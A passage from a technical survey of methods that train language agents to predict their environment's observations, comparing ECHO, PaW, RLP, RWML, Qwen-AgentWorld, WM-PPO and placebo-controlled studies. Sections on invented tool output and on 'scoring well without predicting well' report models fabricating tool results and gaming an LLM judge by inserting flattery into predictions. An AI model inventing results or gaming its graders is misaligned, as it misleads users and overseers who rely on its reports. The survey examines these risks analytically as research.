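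The left-hand term improves predictions for the commands the agent ran, while the right-hand term would make commands with predictable output more likely. ECHO treats finished rollouts as fixed text and computes only the left-hand term, so it never directly makes the agent more likely to run commands that print nothing. A more likely cause of the collapse is interference, in which large prediction updates shift the weights that also determine the agent's commands, and a rare reward is too weak to shift them back. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test what caused the collapse.

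### PaW

A terminal's error messages follow rules, but much of the text that other environments return is arbitrary. WebShop, a simulated online shop used to test agents, lists products with codes such as B07DKGJR74. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that training with ordinary cross-entropy puts too much emphasis on predicting such text. Their June 2026 method, PaW, makes three changes.

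The model trains on the outcomes of only some of its actions. For each action, the trainer averages the negative log-probability of the tokens, which is a sample-based estimate of the policy's entropy, and it keeps the outcomes of the 75% of actions with the highest averages. The model was nearly certain when it chose the other 25%, and their outcomes are more likely to be routine.

It also replaces the loss. Where cross-entropy uses $-\log p$ for a token to which the model gave probability $p$, PaW uses $1-p$, and drops the token altogether once $p$ exceeds 0.2. The table compares how hard each loss pushes up the logit of the true token:

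| Model's probability for the true token | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| PaW | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

In WebShop, the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability are mostly product codes, and PaW nearly ignores them. The researchers inspected 1,000 of these tokens and found that 81% belonged to codes and similar surface detail, while 0.2% mattered to the task. Below the cut-off, PaW's loss applies the same reweighting as Dynamic Fine-Tuning, so it also learns very slowly from behaviour to which the model assigns almost no probability.

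The last change concerns the weight on the prediction loss, which PaW sets separately for each group of rollouts:

$$\lambda_g = 1 - \frac{\text{average reward of the group}}{\text{highest possible reward}}.$$

With one success in eight attempts the weight is 0.875. It is 1 when all eight fail and 0 when all succeed.

Lu and colleagues tested PaW on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it away. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with GiGPO, a variant that gives finer credit to single steps, using three random seeds. The ranges are standard deviations:

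| Model and method | ALFWorld, reward only | ALFWorld, with PaW | WebShop, reward only | WebShop, with PaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 70.0 ± 4.2% | 77.9 ± 2.7% | 60.6 ± 4.6% | 68.6 ± 2.9% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 90.4 ± 1.3% | 66.2 ± 3.4% | 75.3 ± 3.2% |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 ± 5.2% | 80.6 ± 3.1% | 66.5 ± 3.6% | 70.5 ± 2.9% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.8 ± 1.3% | 91.8 ± 1.2% | 73.8 ± 3.2% | 76.7 ± 2.7% |

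All eight comparisons favour PaW. The gains for the 7-billion-parameter model are no larger than the variation between seeds, so the evidence for them is their consistency. On question answering with a search engine, the gain over GRPO was only about 1 point at both sizes tried. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, which reached 4.0% with GRPO and 62.2% with PaW. That model almost never earned a reward with GRPO alone, but with PaW it eventually had some successes by chance, and reward training could then build on them.

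PaW also improved prediction. On each of 256 unseen ALFWorld steps, the model had to pick the true next observation from eight options. The other seven were the results of different actions taken from the same state. The starting model was right 28% of the time, the GRPO model 22% and the PaW model 42%. GRPO made prediction somewhat worse here, whereas in the ECHO experiments it barely changed how well the model predicted terminal output.

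Lu and colleagues also swapped their loss back to cross-entropy. Success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below GRPO with no prediction at all. This looks like a direct contradiction of ECHO, which uses cross-entropy and gains from it. The weights differ greatly, however. PaW's can reach 1, twenty times ECHO's 0.05, and ECHO's own runs could already collapse at 0.2. The swap shows that cross-entropy is harmful at a high weight on noisy text. It doesn't show what cross-entropy would have done on ALFWorld at 0.05. (Further controls, with mismatched and random observations in place of the real ones, brought little or no gain.)

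### Choosing what to predict

PaW judges a token by its probability, which is a rough guide to whether the token matters. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, judge each part of an observation by how well it accounts for what the agent did next. Their method, DGS-WM, appeared in October 2026. It splits an observation into units, which are sentences for search results and blocks such as product cards for web pages. For each unit $c_j$ it hides the rest of the observation and calculates

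$$s_j = \frac{1}{|u|}\,\log \pi(u \mid h, a, c_j),$$

where $h$ is the history, $a$ the action that produced the observation, and $u$ the response that the agent went on to write, with a length of $|u|$ tokens. A unit counts toward the loss only if its score is more than half a standard deviation above the average for that observation. In the git transcript, the line about local changes should score well, because the agent's next message deals with unsaved edits. The method also lowers the weight on text that the model already predicts confidently.

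Ran and colleagues compared this with GRPO and with their own re-run of ECHO at a weight of 0.02. The question-answering figures are the share of exactly correct answers, and "multi-hop" questions need facts from several documents:

| Model | Task | GRPO | With ECHO | With DGS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Single-hop questions | 44.6% | 44.3% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Multi-hop questions | 18.9% | 17.7% | 22.1% |
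| Qwen3-1.7B | WebShop | 37.8% | 40.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Single-hop questions | 45.9% | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Multi-hop questions | 35.8% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 43.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |

ECHO trails reward alone in two of these rows and in five of the paper's twelve other comparisons, which use other models and algorithms. All seven of these cases involve models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while models with 3 billion or more gained from ECHO every time. This fits Shrivastava and colleagues' suggestion that the two objectives compete for limited capacity in a small model.

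The shortfalls are also small. The largest is 1.2 points, on multi-hop questions, and most of it comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much in the average as sets with thousands. ECHO answered 19 of the 125 correctly and GRPO answered 24. Without Bamboogle, the shortfall would be about 0.2 points. So the finding that ECHO sometimes fails to help small search agents is believable, but the evidence that it harms them is weak.

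The score in DGS-WM measures which text agrees with the agent's next response, but that response may have been a mistake. In a failed rollout, the method can therefore select the sentence that misled the agent. Ran and colleagues acknowledge part of this weakness.

In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) present AAWM, a method that replaces the observation with a prediction target built from the agent's own beliefs and questions. At each step of a recorded rollout, the agent writes down three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. For the git task, it might ask whether `cherry-pick` works when there are unsaved edits. A search then collects relevant steps from other rollouts, and a 30-billion-parameter model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent learns to predict the resulting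 text.

AAWM trains in stages and never adds the losses together. Prediction comes first, then brief imitation of 32 demonstrations, then GRPO. It still bears on joint training because it compares targets while holding the later stages fixed. These are the success rates after GRPO:

| Prediction target | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.6% | 59.4% | 70.6% |
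| Next observation | 76.8% | 86.7% | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| AAWM | 83.1% | 90.1% | 73.4% | 76.6% |

On WebShop, the next-observation model predicted a summary of the page instead of the raw text. AAWM kept its lead when the 7-billion-parameter agent wrote its own targets, which suggests that the lead didn't come simply from the larger model's knowledge. It also kept its lead when both methods trained on the same number of target tokens. In another experiment, with four environments and no reward training, predicting raw observations lowered the overall success rate from 61.1% to 59.6%, while AAWM raised it to 69.3%. The written targets aren't always true. Three language models acting as judges found 80% of them supported by the evidence, and people who checked a small sample found 70% supported.

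A model can also be trained to predict the agent's own future actions. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, point out that the commands that led to success are short and all relevant, while a web page or log is long and mostly irrelevant. Their method, CoPE, adds a loss to GRPO on successful rollouts only. At each step, the model receives an extra instruction to write out the next several actions, and the loss compares this forecast with what the agent went on to do, skipping the observations in between. On ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, CoPE needed as little as half the training samples of GRPO. It was up to 1.9 times as efficient as ECHO, which suggests that ECHO had little advantage over GRPO there. But CoPE, like GRPO, depends on success, so it learns nothing from a group of eight failures, where predicting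 observations can help most.

All these methods train prediction and action in shared weights, in the hope that better prediction will lead to better action. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, link the two explicitly, but their predictor is separate from the agent. They note that the length of a text is a poor guide to its importance. In ALFWorld, opening a cabinet may print a long list of useless objects, while heating a mug prints one line and may complete a necessary step. The agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and PPO's value function estimates the chance of success from there. Actions with a higher estimated chance of success get a higher advantage. The success rate rose from 63.5% with plain PPO to 87.5% on ALFWorld, and from 39.3% to 52.9% on ScienceWorld.

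In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues also found that such a model's predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Training harder on observations that reveal new objects would teach the model where objects happened to be in past games.

### Independent runs at Prime Intellect

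The company Prime Intellect tried ECHO on its own tasks soon after the method appeared. *True Agents Model the World* (2026) describes two environments, chosen to contrast. In one, the agent writes programs in Forth, a language that is rare in models' training data. It can submit code, run it and look up the documentation, but it is never shown the tests that determine the reward. In the other, the agent answers questions by searching the web. A compiler's output follows rules that a model can learn, whereas predicting the contents of a web page largely requires already knowing them.

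| Model and environment | Weight on prediction | Result compared with reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, Forth | 0.05 | Collapse on Forth after about 50 steps |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Forth | 0.005 | Mostly better on new Forth problems, then a sudden drop at about 500 steps |
| Qwen3-4B, Forth, 500 steps | 0.05 and 1.0 | Better on harder Forth problems |
| Qwen3-4B, Forth, 1,000 steps | 0.5 | Better if the loss leaves out the documentation; otherwise collapse at about 600 steps |
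| Qwen3-4B, web search | 0.05 | Better on new questions, then a drop shortly before step 600 |

GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, collapsed at the weight that Shrivastava and colleagues recommend but did well at a tenth of it. The much smaller Qwen3-4B tolerated a weight of 1.0 for 500 steps. Size may not explain the difference, because the two models were also trained with different optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. Prime Intellect also averages the loss over a whole batch of rollouts, whereas ECHO averages it within each rollout. A weight tuned in one piece of software, such as 0.05, is therefore a poor guide to the right weight in another.

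Transfer to other tasks was mixed. Qwen3-4B models that learned to predict Forth output became better at Wordle, a word-guessing game, in every set of runs. On web questions, they did better than the reward-only model in the 500-step runs and worse in the 1,000-step runs. On a set of tool-use tasks, they usually did worse, but they did better when training had limited them to 10 turns. Prime Intellect attributes the web results to how often each model had learned to search, since frequent searching is enough to answer many of those questions.

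The late drops look like overfitting. GLM-4.5-Air had trained on each of its 419 Forth problems nearly ten times when its score fell. Prime Intellect places the web-search drop after about one pass through the data, but at 16 questions per step, one pass through the 2,230 questions takes about 140 steps, so the model had probably trained on each question four times. In the Forth runs with Qwen3-4B, predicting only the output of code caused no overfitting in 38 passes. The company concludes that output a model can memorise can safely stay in the loss only briefly, while output that follows rules can stay much longer. The comparison is loose because the runs differ in several respects, but it supports the concern in *ReToolSQL* that a database agent trained on its observations would memorise the rows.

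In contrast to ECHO, Prime Intellect found that task performance clearly fell when it set the reward loss to zero, and it advises against ever doing so. Its runs were short and started from an ordinary Qwen3-4B. In ECHO, Shrivastava and colleagues started from an agent already trained on both losses, and on unfamiliar tasks they filtered out rollouts with malformed commands. ECHO's gains without the reward loss may well depend on those conditions.

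In the same early runs, Prime Intellect measured how well its models predicted 200 short Wikipedia extracts. Reward training barely changed this, but every model that learned to predict tool output also got better at predicting Wikipedia, with the largest gain after training on web search. Predicting observations, as ECHO does, seems to restore some of the general prediction skill that later training had suppressed. OpenAI's pre-training mix for InstructGPT had the same purpose.

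### Does predicting tool output teach a model to invent it?

Most agent developers still mask observations. *FaithEyes* (2026), which trains models to inspect images with code, calls this one of two essential rules for stable SFT, so that the model learns to write code and answers instead of predicting feedback. Verma (2026) gives the strongest warning in the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, saying that a model trained on tool results learns to "hallucinate the environment" by writing what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling it. A web agent might then make up prices or a confirmation page, and the problem would not show in its training loss, which would still fall smoothly.

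The chapter that makes this argument reports no experiment. *Tool-Star* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools, and the reward quickly collapsed to −1 when tool results were not masked from the reward loss. Applying that loss to tool results penalises true output after a failure. ECHO and its successors don't do this, so the collapse doesn't support the argument against them.

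Whether Verma's mechanism applies depends on where the model would invent a result. The real output normally appears after every command, so to invent one, the model has to continue past its command and write the terminal's output itself, or cite a result it never received in its reasoning or final answer. ECHO's loss covers only the output inside the terminal's turn, so it doesn't directly train either behaviour. It could still encourage them through the shared weights, and a model that can guess what a command will print may stop running the command.

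Verma's warning concerns SFT, where nothing penalises a made-up result. Joint training adds a reward, which makes inventions that lead to failure less likely, because a made-up test log doesn't make the real tests pass. The reward doesn't discourage a guess that happens to be right, or a false claim in a closing message that the test program doesn't check.

None of these experiments measured how often the agents invented output. Shrivastava and colleagues counted successes, turns and timeouts, and measured the loss on real output. Lu and colleagues added the multiple-choice test, and Ran and colleagues scored only final answers and purchases. Cai and colleagues checked whether the training targets were true but did not check the finished agent's statements. Higher success rates make it unlikely that the agents were inventing output constantly, but they don't rule out a modest increase.

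Prime Intellect's records of tool use come closest to answering the question, but they are ambiguous. Early in training, the models that predicted tool output looked up the Forth documentation more often than the reward-only model did, which is the opposite of what Verma's argument implies. Later, in the longest runs, they looked it up far less often than the reward-only model did. They may have learned the language by then, or they may have been guessing what the documentation contained, and the number of look-ups isn't enough to tell which.

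A direct test would take little compute: train two copies of an agent, one with the prediction loss and one without, give both a tool that sometimes returns nothing, and count how often each reports a result anyway. Released models sometimes describe tool results they never received, but unless their developers publish the loss masks, we can't tell from these cases whether training on observations is the cause.

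## Experiments that reward a model for predicting well

Joint training uses separate losses for prediction and action. Another group of methods makes prediction the task and trains it by reward. The model writes some reasoning, predicts what comes next, and receives a score for how well the prediction matches what came next. The prediction loss can't easily teach such reasoning, because ordinary text seldom includes what people thought before writing it. A policy gradient doesn't need recorded reasoning, because it learns from the model's own attempts.

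### The next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, applied this to ordinary text. Given "your local changes would be", the model reasons about what could follow and then commits to an answer such as "overwritten". The reward for a prediction $\hat y$ is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y \text{ matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

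The researchers used GRPO, with eight attempts per position, on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their text was a set of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and they skipped positions where a small model was already nearly certain of the next token. These are the shares of next tokens that the model got right in held-out text:

| | Easy positions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
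| Most probable token, no reasoning | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Prediction after reasoning, before training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Prediction after reasoning, after training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Before training, reasoning made the predictions far worse, so most of the improvement from training only made up for that. The net gain is 3 to 4 points, and the model must generate a passage of reasoning for each token it predicts.

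Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text. On 200 separate questions, this lowered the model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%, while training with the reward raised it to 56.3%. However, the two runs used different amounts of computation. The 40-point fall also looks more like the model lost the habit of reasoning at length than like it forgot mathematics, since the training text consisted of finished solutions. The reward's 5-point gain over the original model is therefore a fairer measure of its effect than its lead over next-token training.

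### A thought that helps

A right-or-wrong reward gives no credit to a thought that raised the true token's probability from 1% to 40% if the model then named a different token. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from NVIDIA, reward the rise itself. The model reads the text so far, $x_{<t}$, and writes a thought $c$. The reward is

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

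where $x_t$ is the true next token. The baseline $\bar p$ is a slowly moving average of the model's recent versions, which predicts the same token without a thought. Suppose it gives "overwritten" a probability of 0.5, and the model samples three thoughts:

| Thought | Probability of "overwritten" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git is refusing to destroy unsaved edits | 0.9 | +0.59 | +0.93 |
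| This is an error message | 0.5 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Git is about to save the edits | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.99 |

Each thought's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, multiplied here by 3/2 to correct for including the thought's own reward in that average. The reward's average over the tokens that could come next equals the amount by which the thought lowers the cross-entropy.

In the algorithm published by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the baseline has no effect on the update, although they say that updating the baseline slowly limits reward hacking. All thoughts at one position share the same baseline, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. With a baseline of 0.3 instead of 0.5, every reward in the table would rise by 0.51, but every advantage would stay the same.

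RLP updates the model only on the tokens of the thought, not on the prediction that follows, so it uses the half of the gradient that ECHO leaves out. It favours thoughts that make the next token predictable, and the prediction itself changes only through the shared weights. That incentive would be risky for commands, which can affect what the model has to predict, but a thought can't change the next token of a finished text.

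Writing thoughts is expensive, so RLP scored only one random token per document. Even so, 170 million tokens of text took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average scores on mathematics and science tests were:

| Further training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Next-token loss, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
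| Next-token loss, same computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

RLP also beat a re-run of Reinforcement Pre-Training by 42.9 to 35.7 with equal computation.

RLP's lead shrinks after the usual later training. In a run that matched the amount of text but not the computation, its lead over next-token training fell from 5.2 points to 2.6 after SFT and reward training. For a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, the lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8, against a baseline trained on about 200 billion more tokens. Much of the early lead probably comes from reasoning before answering, which both models learn in later training.

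### The next sentence

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, extend the target to a sentence. Their method, RLPT, uses a second language model $G$ to judge whether the prediction $\hat s$ means the same as the true text $s$:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(\hat s, s) = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Some tasks show the model only the text before a gap, and others also show the sentence after it. At first the judge accepted a prediction only if its content matched that of a single target sentence. This worked poorly because a sentence can contain anything from a single formula to the solution of a whole subproblem, and the model often wrote past the end of its target. The researchers then showed the judge several following sentences and had it accept any prediction that matched their beginning, which improved results in mathematics.

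RLPT raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with the same model after a brief SFT stage. Li and colleagues don't report a next-token baseline trained with equal computation, so the results don't show that RLPT beats ordinary training on the same text. Reward training on mathematics problems brought the AIME score to 27.6% without RLPT and 29.9% after it.

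### The next state, scored by meaning

An agent's own transcripts can supply the targets too. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduces RWML, which cuts the model's rollouts into single steps. For each step, the model reads the history and the action, reasons, and predicts the next state $\hat s$. An embedding model $E$ turns the prediction and the real state $s$ into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The reward is

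$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat s), E(s)\big) < \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with a fixed threshold $\tau$.

The paper argues that a token-level loss rewards exact wording over meaning and can make the model collapse. In ALFWorld, an agent that walks to a side table might find a mug, a pepper shaker and a tomato. A model that predicts those three objects in another order has described the scene correctly, but its cross-entropy on the real sentence is still high.

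The researchers compared the two on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B, and on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test with tools, with Qwen3-8B:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Next states, token-level loss | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task reward only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Token-level loss, then task reward | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9% | 43.7% |

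RWML improved the agents without any information about whether they succeeded. It reduced invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench from 24.9% to 8.8%. It also damaged old skills less than the token-level loss did. After training on ALFWorld, the score on a general-knowledge test fell by 2.4 points with RWML and by 10.1 points with the token-level loss.

The two models differed in more than their loss, however. The RWML model reasoned before predicting, while the other learned to write the next state without reasoning, which could by itself harm an agent that needs to think before acting. Token-level prediction helped agents in the ECHO and Early Experience experiments, where the same training also covered actions. RWML therefore did better than this baseline, but the result doesn't show that token-level losses are worse in general.

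A control run that used the same data but rewarded the model only for correct format scored 15.1% on ALFWorld and 32.2% on τ²-Bench, barely above the untrained model. The paper concludes that the gains came from learning the environment. The placebo tests include an audit of RWML-style training that examines this inference.

### A model that stands in for the environment

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trains models to imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, websites and Android phones. Training begins with the ordinary next-token loss on recorded environment replies and on professional texts in fields such as law and medicine. When a reply only repeats the agent's input, the loss counts only 5% of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples then teaches the model to reason before it predicts a reply. The last stage is reward training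 on about 92,000 recorded steps.

In that stage, a language model compares each prediction with the real reply and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The average score is multiplied by 5, for a maximum of 25 points. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25 points. The team mixes the language model's reward and the program's reward at a ratio of 9:1.

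On the team's own benchmark, this training raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter model from 47.7 to 56.4 and that of a 397-billion-parameter model from 54.7 to 58.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. The benchmark measures the same five qualities as the training reward, which gives the trained models an advantage.

The first use of such a model is as a simulator in which a separate agent trains by reward. Plain simulation did little for agents that call software tools. The gains came when instructions told the simulator to make trouble, for instance by returning errors or incomplete results:

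| Test of tool use | Before | Plain simulation | Simulation with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 31.5% | 36.1% |
| MCPMark | 21.5% | 24.6% | 33.8% |

For search agents, the simulator generated fictional worlds so that the agent couldn't answer from memory. Training in them for 60 steps raised the agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the web, from 34.0 to 50.3, while the same number of steps with a real search engine raised it to 45.6. The simulated result snippets left out full answers, and the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt. With the real engine, it ended up opening only 1.5. The simulator therefore seems to have worked better because it made the task harder, rather than because it imitated the web accurately.

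The second use is as a warm-up, where the same model first learns to predict and then acts. After reward training on prediction alone, a 35-billion-parameter model rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 64.5% to 67.9% on the software-repair test SWE-Bench Verified, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, a set of everyday digital tasks absent from its prediction training. The share of correct forecasts in the agent's reasoning also rose, from 69.9% to 78.3%, though each version was graded on the forecasts it chose to make.

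Training started from an internal checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, and no control model received the same amount of reward training on another task. The released Qwen model of the same size scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval without any of this prediction training. At least on that test, the warm-up may produce improvements that the usual later training would also have produced.

### Judging actions by their predicted results

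Gao and colleagues still train the predictor on log-likelihood, but use reward to judge what it predicts. In their method, WM-PPO, PPO's value function (the critic) scores the result that a separate world model predicts for each proposed action. The policy samples four actions at each step but executes only the first. If one action scores higher than the other three, it gets an extra advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each, with both amounts multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. This lets the policy learn about actions it never executed. The full method also uses the average of the four scores as an additional target for the critic.

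One ScienceWorld task is to select a non-living thing and move it into a box. The game lets the agent select air, but air can't go into the box. Across three training runs, the critics assigned values of 0.03 to 0.34 to the predicted result of selecting air, and 0.54 to 0.80 to the predicted result of walking to the hallway. When the researchers continued the game from each choice, none of the 24 attempts succeeded after selecting air, and 19 of 24 succeeded after walking to the hallway.

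To test whether the world model has to keep learning, they froze one copy after the warm-up:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar number of real steps | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with branching attempts, no predictions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Fixed world model | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Continually updated world model | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Continually updated, with the critic target | 87.5% | 52.9% |

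The fixed model did no better than branching attempts without predictions, although it was run only once and the others three times each. On ScienceWorld, its accuracy fell as the policy changed. This is more direct evidence that predictions go out of date than the comparison in OBSSPEC, where the updated predictor may have done better than the frozen one only because it had trained for longer.

In the table, 15 of the 24 points gained on ALFWorld came with the branching attempts. Some refinements of PPO with no world model reached 86% to 87% on ALFWorld, but the best of them reached 46.5% on ScienceWorld, so the ScienceWorld results are the stronger evidence for WM-PPO. PaW, which trains the policy itself to predict observations, scored 85.4% on ALFWorld but only 35.6% on ScienceWorld, in one run each. WM-PPO's extra predictions took 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as plain PPO.

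### Scoring well without predicting well

A language model judge is the easiest scorer to fool. In the RWML experiments, replacing the embedding score with a judge's graded score cut ALFWorld success from 32.6% to 3.6%, and replacing it with a judge's yes-or-no score cut success to 14.5%. The judge sometimes rewarded responses that exploited it. To guard against this, RWML uses the embedding model with a threshold, so that small increases in similarity add no reward.

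The Qwen Team saw its model insert praise into the predicted replies, such as a claim that an operation had filled in every field correctly. The team now shows the judge only the marked prediction, without the reasoning, and requires an exact match wherever the reply is fully determined, as when a command prints a known file. The rule-based reward is the third defence, but it looks weak in a 9:1 mix that favours the judge's score. If the mix is a weighted sum, flattery that raised the judge's average from 3 to 5 would add 9 points, while failing the program's check would subtract 2.5.

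A model can also earn easy reward from repetitive data. About 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid, and the reply to an invalid action is easy to predict. RWML discards most of the steps that a lightly trained model already predicts well. Without this filter, the success rate fell to 2.9%. The drop largely disappeared when the rollouts contained no invalid actions, which suggests that the repetitive data caused it.

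Dong and colleagues argue that an exact, rule-based reward minimises the risk of hacking, and it does rule out flattery. But any correct beginning earns the full reward, so a longer prediction can't earn more and is more likely to be wrong. This hardly matters when the model predicts a single token. In RLPT, which also accepts a correct beginning, a model could learn to write a safe opening phrase instead of an informative sentence. Li and colleagues report that the relaxed reward led to longer responses, but a response includes the reasoning, so its length doesn't show whether the predictions themselves got longer.

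In WM-PPO, the critic can overrate certain predicted states. To check for this, the researchers return to earlier steps, actually run a different action, and compare the final results with the critic's preference. In training, they weight each preference by how accurate similar ones have recently been. When they gave all preferences full weight, success on ScienceWorld rose fastest at first but then grew no faster than with plain PPO.

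The dark-room objection doesn't apply to these methods, because none of them rewards an agent for choosing actions with predictable results. The text or the recorded action is fixed before the model predicts, and WM-PPO scores a predicted state only by how likely it is to lead to success.

### What survives of the log-likelihood

Like ordinary prediction, all these methods take the correct answers from the text or the environment, so nobody has to label them. Only some of them still reward calibrated probabilities. RLP does, because its reward uses cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. In the example of the failed build, where three causes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a thought that leaves the model with those probabilities gets an average log score of −0.94. A thought that moves the first cause to 0.98 and the others to 0.01 each gets −2.31. Under the right-or-wrong reward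 of Reinforcement Pre-Training, the model instead gets the highest average reward by always naming the first cause.

The right-or-wrong scores also discard much of the information in the model's attempts. When all eight attempts at a token are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. RLP can still rank the thoughts by how much probability the model gave the true token after each one.

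How precisely a model learns to predict depends on how its predictions are scored. RWML gives no additional reward for accuracy once a prediction is within its threshold. An embedding may place two git messages close together when they differ only in the label `650dba4`, yet a wrong label would make the next command fail. The Qwen Team's judge requires an exact match for content that is already determined, such as this label, but accepts any plausible value for a timestamp, which no model could foresee.

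A simulator should also reproduce the variety of real outcomes, which cross-entropy training preserves. If a download fails one time in ten, a model trained with cross-entropy should simulate a failure about one time in ten, but a model rewarded for resembling the real reply earns the highest average reward by predicting success every time. The Qwen Team did not measure whether its simulator underproduces rare failures, but its tool-using agents improved most when written instructions made the simulator include failures.

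## Placebo tests of whether correct prediction is what helps

Agents often act better after learning to predict their environment, but better prediction may not be the cause. The same training updates the model's weights hundreds of times and may remove habits such as repeating a failed command. Comparing an agent before and after training measures all these effects together.

Patients who take a pill may recover for reasons unrelated to the drug, so medical researchers give some patients a pill that lacks only the active ingredient. A placebo for prediction training keeps the prompts, the scoring and the number of updates, but removes the match between actions and their real outcomes by pairing each action with the outcome of a different one. If correct prediction is what helps, the placebo should worsen both the model's predictions and its success at tasks.

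The control in the RWML experiments, which rewarded only correct format, was a weak placebo. When all eight predictions in a group have the right format, their rewards are equal, so GRPO's advantages are zero. The control model may have gained almost nothing because its weights hardly changed.

### Four versions of the same training

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran stronger controls on RWML-style training. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 20,000 recorded steps from each of two text environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

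One version of the model earned a reward of 1 when its prediction was close enough in meaning to the true next observation, as in RWML. Another earned the same reward for matching a real observation from a different step. A third was rewarded according to a coin flip, regardless of what it wrote. The baseline was an untrained copy.

The researchers then gave each model 64 attempts at every task. A separate language model judged its predictions on 1,200 unseen steps, ignoring details that nobody could foresee, such as the contents of a closed drawer. These are the ALFWorld results when the prompt listed the available actions:

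| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Correct predictions | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 24.7% |
| True next observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Coin-flip reward | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% | 1.9% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model a much worse predictor than it had been at the start, yet the model still gained 23 points, compared with 26 from true observations. With the coin flip, it gained 19. True observations led to better results than mismatched ones on single attempts, but this advantage was gone by eight attempts.

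The coin flip also raised prediction accuracy by 7 points, compared with 11 for true observations. So better prediction doesn't prove that the model learned about its environment from the reward. The model may have become better at using what it already knew.

Self-distillation gave a similar result. The student learned to match the token probabilities of a fixed copy of the model that had the next observation in its prompt. Pass@1 was 29.3% when the copy was given true observations and 26.7% when it was given mismatched ones. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) also cites a study by Wang in which much of the gain from prediction training remained with a placebo.

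### When the agent writes its own actions

The agents did far worse when the prompt described the format of an action but didn't list the options:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Steps with no valid action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 1.1% | 98.4% |
| True next observations | 9.0% | 52.9% | 65.3% |
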